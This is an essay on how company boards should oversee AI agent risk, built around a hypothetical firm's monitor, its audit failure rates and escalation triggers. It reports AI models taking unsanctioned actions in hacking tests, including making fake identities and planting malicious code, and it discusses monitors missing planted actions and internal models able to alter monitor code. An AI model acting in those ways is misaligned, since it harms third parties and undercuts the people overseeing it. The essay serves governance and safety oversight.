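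Larkmoor expects customers to give the agent 10 million tasks a day. Its researchers ran 20 million simulated tasks and found four serious unauthorised actions, meaning ones the customer had not allowed and that would do real damage or break into someone else's system. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported real examples. Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

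Four actions in 20 million tasks is one per 5 million, or two a day. Larkmoor also has a monitor, software that watches the agent and blocks suspicious steps. The team that built the monitor says it stops 90% of these actions.

2 × 365 = 730 a year without the monitor

730 × (1 − 0.90) = 73 a year with it

The researchers should also tell the board how uncertain this is. With only four events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 18 million tasks to one in 2 million, or roughly 20 to 190 actions a year with the same monitor. Customers may also use the agent in ways the simulation did not include. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as separate methods, each with its own shortcomings.

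Larkmoor's board decided last year to tolerate no more than 100 serious unauthorised actions a year from this kind of product. The chief executive points out that 73 is below that limit, expects revenue of $2 million a day, names the executive who will be responsible for the agent, and asks to release it.

Internal audit, which reports to the board separately, planted 200 unauthorised actions of kinds the monitor's builders had not used in their own tests. The monitor stopped 140 of them, or 70%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

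730 × (1 − 0.70) = 219 a year

The share of actions the monitor missed rose from 10% to 30%, so three times as many got through, even though its success rate fell by less than a quarter. Directors should therefore ask for the share missed. Such surprises happen in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to an unreleased model after it behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not captured.

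The board can also work out how good the monitor has to be. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control, so that when the risk measure reaches a set level, the control measure must reach one too. At 730 actions a year and a limit of 100, the monitor must stop at least 1 − 100/730 of them, or about 86%. If customers gave the agent twice as many tasks, the monitor would have to stop about 93%, so a monitor that was good enough at launch can become inadequate as use grows.

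### Why 219 does not settle the matter

Given the audit's findings, the release is outside the board's tolerance. Management says staff can repair the monitor in six weeks, and offers three choices for that period.

| Choice for the next six weeks | Serious actions expected to get through | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|
| Release in full | 25 | None |
| Release with a cap of 4 million tasks a day | 10 | $50 million |
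| Wait | None from customers' use | $84 million |

Waiting would cost $84 million and prevent about 25 serious actions, or roughly $3.4 million for each one. Whether that is too much depends on what the actions do. If each costs a customer $200,000 to put right, the total harm is $5 million, far less than the cost of waiting. But if one action in 250 set off an incident that did $1 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $100 million, and waiting would be worth it on financial grounds alone. Larkmoor doesn't have enough data to tell whether the rate is closer to one in 250 or one in 25,000.

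The average also doesn't show how suddenly the harm might happen or who might suffer it. Every copy of the agent shares the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a trick that works on all of them could cause a year's worth of harmful actions in one afternoon. The people harmed may never have agreed to use the product. The directors have to decide how much weight to give these possibilities, because the company will be imposing the risk on others.

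Developers have already answered similar questions differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies may have been right, since their models and evidence were different, but neither could have decided from a test score alone.

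Suppose Larkmoor's directors choose the cap. At 4 million tasks a day, even the faulty monitor would let through about 88 serious actions a year, which is within the limit. They also forbid the agent to move money, and they require the auditors to test the repaired monitor before management lifts the cap. A more cautious board could reasonably wait the six weeks. The directors should not raise the limit to 250 that afternoon to make the release fit. They may change the limit, but they should do so openly, with written reasons, and preferably when no launch depends on it.

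The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended much of this in 2023. It advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place. The document predates the wide use of agents, but Larkmoor's case shows why thresholds should be set in advance, since without the limit of 100, management could have described 219 as acceptable.

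### The board's standing list

Directors should themselves make any decision that sets or raises the amount of risk the company accepts, or in which executives would otherwise be judging their own work. They can delegate most other decisions. Larkmoor's case suggests ten matters that the board should revisit regularly.

Risk tolerance comes first on the board's list of decisions because every later judgement depends on it. Release is on the list because it exposes outsiders to the risk and is hard to reverse once customers rely on the product. Conditions for stopping are there because a pause is so expensive that executives will find reasons to avoid one. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed conditions for halting development as a common feature of developers' policies. But Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider"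 for major steps like a pause, and don't make clear who makes the final decision.

Those conditions should cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A board could require management to give it this documentation for the largest runs.

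Security matters because a thief who copied Larkmoor's model could run it without the monitor. The estimate would then be 730 actions a year at the same volume of use, or far more if the thief wanted them. Gomez and colleagues note that controls built into a model do not stop someone from stealing it.

A cut to safety staffing or computing can undo a decision that the board has already made, even though it may look like an ordinary budget matter. If Larkmoor repaired its monitor to stop 90% of serious actions, but then ran it on only half of the agent's tasks to save computing power, it would stop only 45% of them, and about 400 a year would get through.

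Directors need to hear about incidents and near misses because these are the quickest way to learn that an estimate was wrong. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) includes six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Directors should see such reports before the public does, along with the cases the company decided not to publish.

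Executive pay affects what management recommends. If Larkmoor's chief executive earns a bonus for launching this quarter, a six-week delay could cost the person requesting the launch a lot of money. Paying bonuses for having few incidents would be little better, since it would reward executives for not finding them. The board could instead hold back part of executives' pay for several years and cancel it if they are found to have concealed a serious problem.

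Evaluators and internal auditors need the board's protection because their findings can delay a product. Larkmoor's directors learned of the 219 only because management could not edit the audit. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution. Directors should settle any dispute about access to evidence, since management may be withholding it.

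Staff also need a protected way to reach directors, so that directors hear concerns from current employees rather than read them in the news after someone has left. Fortune (2026) reported in September on the resignation of Marks, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marks also said that more senior employees were more concerned. This is one person's impression, but a board could check it by talking to senior researchers without executives in the room.

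| Matter | Directors decide | Management or staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The limits, and any increase | How to stay within them |
| Release | Models that cross a danger threshold or come close to a limit | Other releases and routine updates |
| Internal use | Which powerful unreleased models staff may use widely, and with what permissions | Projects within those permissions |
| Security | How capable an attacker the company must be able to resist | The technical defences |
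| Incidents and near misses | Which events staff must report to the board | Investigation and repair |
| Safety staffing and computing | The minimum budget, and any cut | How to divide it among teams |
| Executive pay | Bonuses, delayed pay and cancellation | Pay for other staff |
| Evaluators' independence | Appointment, dismissal and disputes over access | Timetables and secure facilities |
| Channels for staff | Complaints about executives, and protection from retaliation | Other complaints |
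| Conditions for stopping | The conditions, and restarts after the most serious events | Stopping, immediately |

Much of this list has had expert support for years. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices, and 51 replied. A majority supported every practice but one. The 50 included a board risk committee, internal audit, and treating internal use of a model much like external release. Because the researchers chose whom to invite, the survey shows what a selected group of experts thought in 2023. It doesn't show whether the practices work.

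### Why internal use belongs on the list

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

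OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered the internal-use question more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot test these models, so the report does not establish how dangerous the models are. But neither reply, as Mills quotes it, disputes that staff have these doubts. OpenAI's account of the model it paused in the summer also supports part of the story.

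A board that reviews only releases would stop overseeing a model just when management decided it was too dangerous to sell. With no release planned, no decision would reach the directors, and employees could go on using the model. This problem is already more than hypothetical. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were heavily using Model 2, which the company had no plans to release, for coding, agent work and generating data.

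Internal use also involves fewer tasks but more access. Suppose Larkmoor's staff give an unreleased model 100,000 tasks a day. At one serious action per 5 million tasks, the formula gives about seven a year before any monitoring, compared with 730 for the customers' agent. But the internal model can change Larkmoor's code, perhaps including the monitor's code, so one action could do more harm than hundreds by the customers' agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. Directors should receive separate figures for each stage.

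### A one-page report with escalation triggers

OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. Directors also need to know what level of each measure should worry them. Larkmoor's report might look like this for the first full quarter after auditors approved the repaired monitor and management lifted the cap.

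| Measure | This quarter | What triggers escalation, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Serious unauthorised actions known to have got through | 22 | More than 25: committee meets within a week. Any with irreversible harm: chair hears within 24 hours |
| Planted actions the monitor missed, as measured by auditors | 12% | More than 14%: committee meets within a week |
| Internal tests or use with monitoring off | None | Any: chair hears within 24 hours |
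| Unauthorised access to a model's files | None | Any: chair hears within 24 hours |
| Safety tests skipped or cut short | 1 | Any before a release: the release waits for the committee |
| Safety computing delivered, as a share of what the board approved | 85% | Below 90%: chief executive explains at the next meeting |
| Staff warnings unanswered after 30 days | 1 | Any about an executive: straight to the chair |
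| Evaluators' requests that management refused | 2 | Any refusal: committee reviews it within two weeks |

Below the table, the head of internal audit would write a few sentences on what the figures leave out, because BP's directors received figures that omitted the most important warning signs. Management would add the decisions it wants from the board and the best argument against each.

The directors would have three things to pursue in this report: management has provided too little computing for safety, it has refused two requests from evaluators, and someone skipped a test. These may matter more than the 22 serious actions, which are within the limit.

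Triggers will sometimes produce false alarms. If the true average were 22 serious actions a quarter, chance alone would push the count above 25 in roughly one quarter in five. That seems acceptable, because a false alarm only means an extra meeting for the committee. The count includes only the actions that somebody noticed, so the auditors' figure appears beside it. If the count falls while the monitor misses more planted actions, the drop may be because Larkmoor is noticing a smaller share of serious actions.

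The rules should make it easier to stop an agent than to restart it. An engineer on duty should be able to stop an agent without asking anyone, and should not be penalized if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. After the most serious events, a restart should need the committee's approval, since by then there is time to think and the people who want to resume work are usually under pressure to meet a deadline.

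### Whether directors can do this well

Most directors could not build Larkmoor's monitor or say why it failed, but they only had to notice that two teams had reported different figures, ask how each had tested the monitor, and decide what to do about a risk above their limit. However, directors without technical knowledge depend heavily on independent information. Without the auditors, the same directors would probably have approved the release at 73, whereas an AI researcher on the board might have asked what kinds of misbehaviour the builders had tested.

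In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state company law require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would oversee regular safety audits and be modeled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They suggest that a venture capital association could publish a list of willing candidates, but the association's members invest in these companies, so the candidates might not be fully independent.

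Experts would help, as Paul Christiano's appointment may at OpenAI, but a committee of only AI researchers could have gaps. In the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the usual way large companies track all their risks together. That share was higher than for any other practice. A committee with one or two AI researchers and someone who has run safety in another dangerous industry would probably be better than a committee of three people with the same training.

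AI development moves faster than boards meet, but major releases are infrequent enough for boards to keep up. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, which is longer than the gap between quarterly meetings. The figure dates from 2024, and the pace may have increased since. Developers have also shown that they can wait. After the Hugging Face break-in and the findings about Astra, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Two weeks is enough time for a board committee to meet by video.

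An agent that is breaking into another company could do the damage within minutes. No board can respond that fast, and neither can most chief executives, so staff must have the authority to stop it. Directors set the conditions for stopping beforehand and decide afterwards whether to restart. Even the rapid audit reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, so a board that wants an investigation finished before a launch has to ask for it well in advance.

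Directors who ask to approve everything risk micromanaging the company. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions of models it does not intend to release. A board that voted on each version would do it as badly as a bank's board voting on every loan model, and it would struggle to judge management's decisions after making so many of them itself. Larkmoor's directors avoided this by setting a limit and a few conditions, without telling engineers how to repair the monitor or which customers to serve first. Directors should usually leave alone any matter that stays within the limits they have set, even if they would have handled it differently.

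The worry that board approval gives executives cover is harder to answer. Executives could bring a release to the board the day before launch, after the company has promised it to customers, and then tell the public that directors approved it. The directors would have taken responsibility for a decision they had little choice about. They may also like the arrangement, because a well-documented review protects them from lawsuits.

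A company can document its risks carefully and still fail to control them. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit bureau that hackers broke into in 2017. It had documented risk registers and incident policies but had not fixed vulnerabilities it knew about. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog article on boards and AI, the company director Nora Denzel uses the term "vibe governance" for cases where a company has a policy, a framework, training and a tool, but nobody can show that the controls work.

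The best protection is for Larkmoor's directors to see the evidence before the company announces a date or signs contracts that depend on the release, when refusing would still be easy. The minutes should record what management asked for, what the auditors found, which alternatives the directors considered and who disagreed. The company could then publish how often the board had refused, delayed or changed a proposal, without naming the models.

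A low number of rejections would be ambiguous, since good managers learn not to propose what the board will reject. Outsiders could tell more by comparing management's original requests with the board's decisions. At Larkmoor, management asked for a full release and got one with a cap, a ban on moving money and a second audit. If a board approves every request unchanged for several years while audits keep finding faults, its approval probably adds very little.
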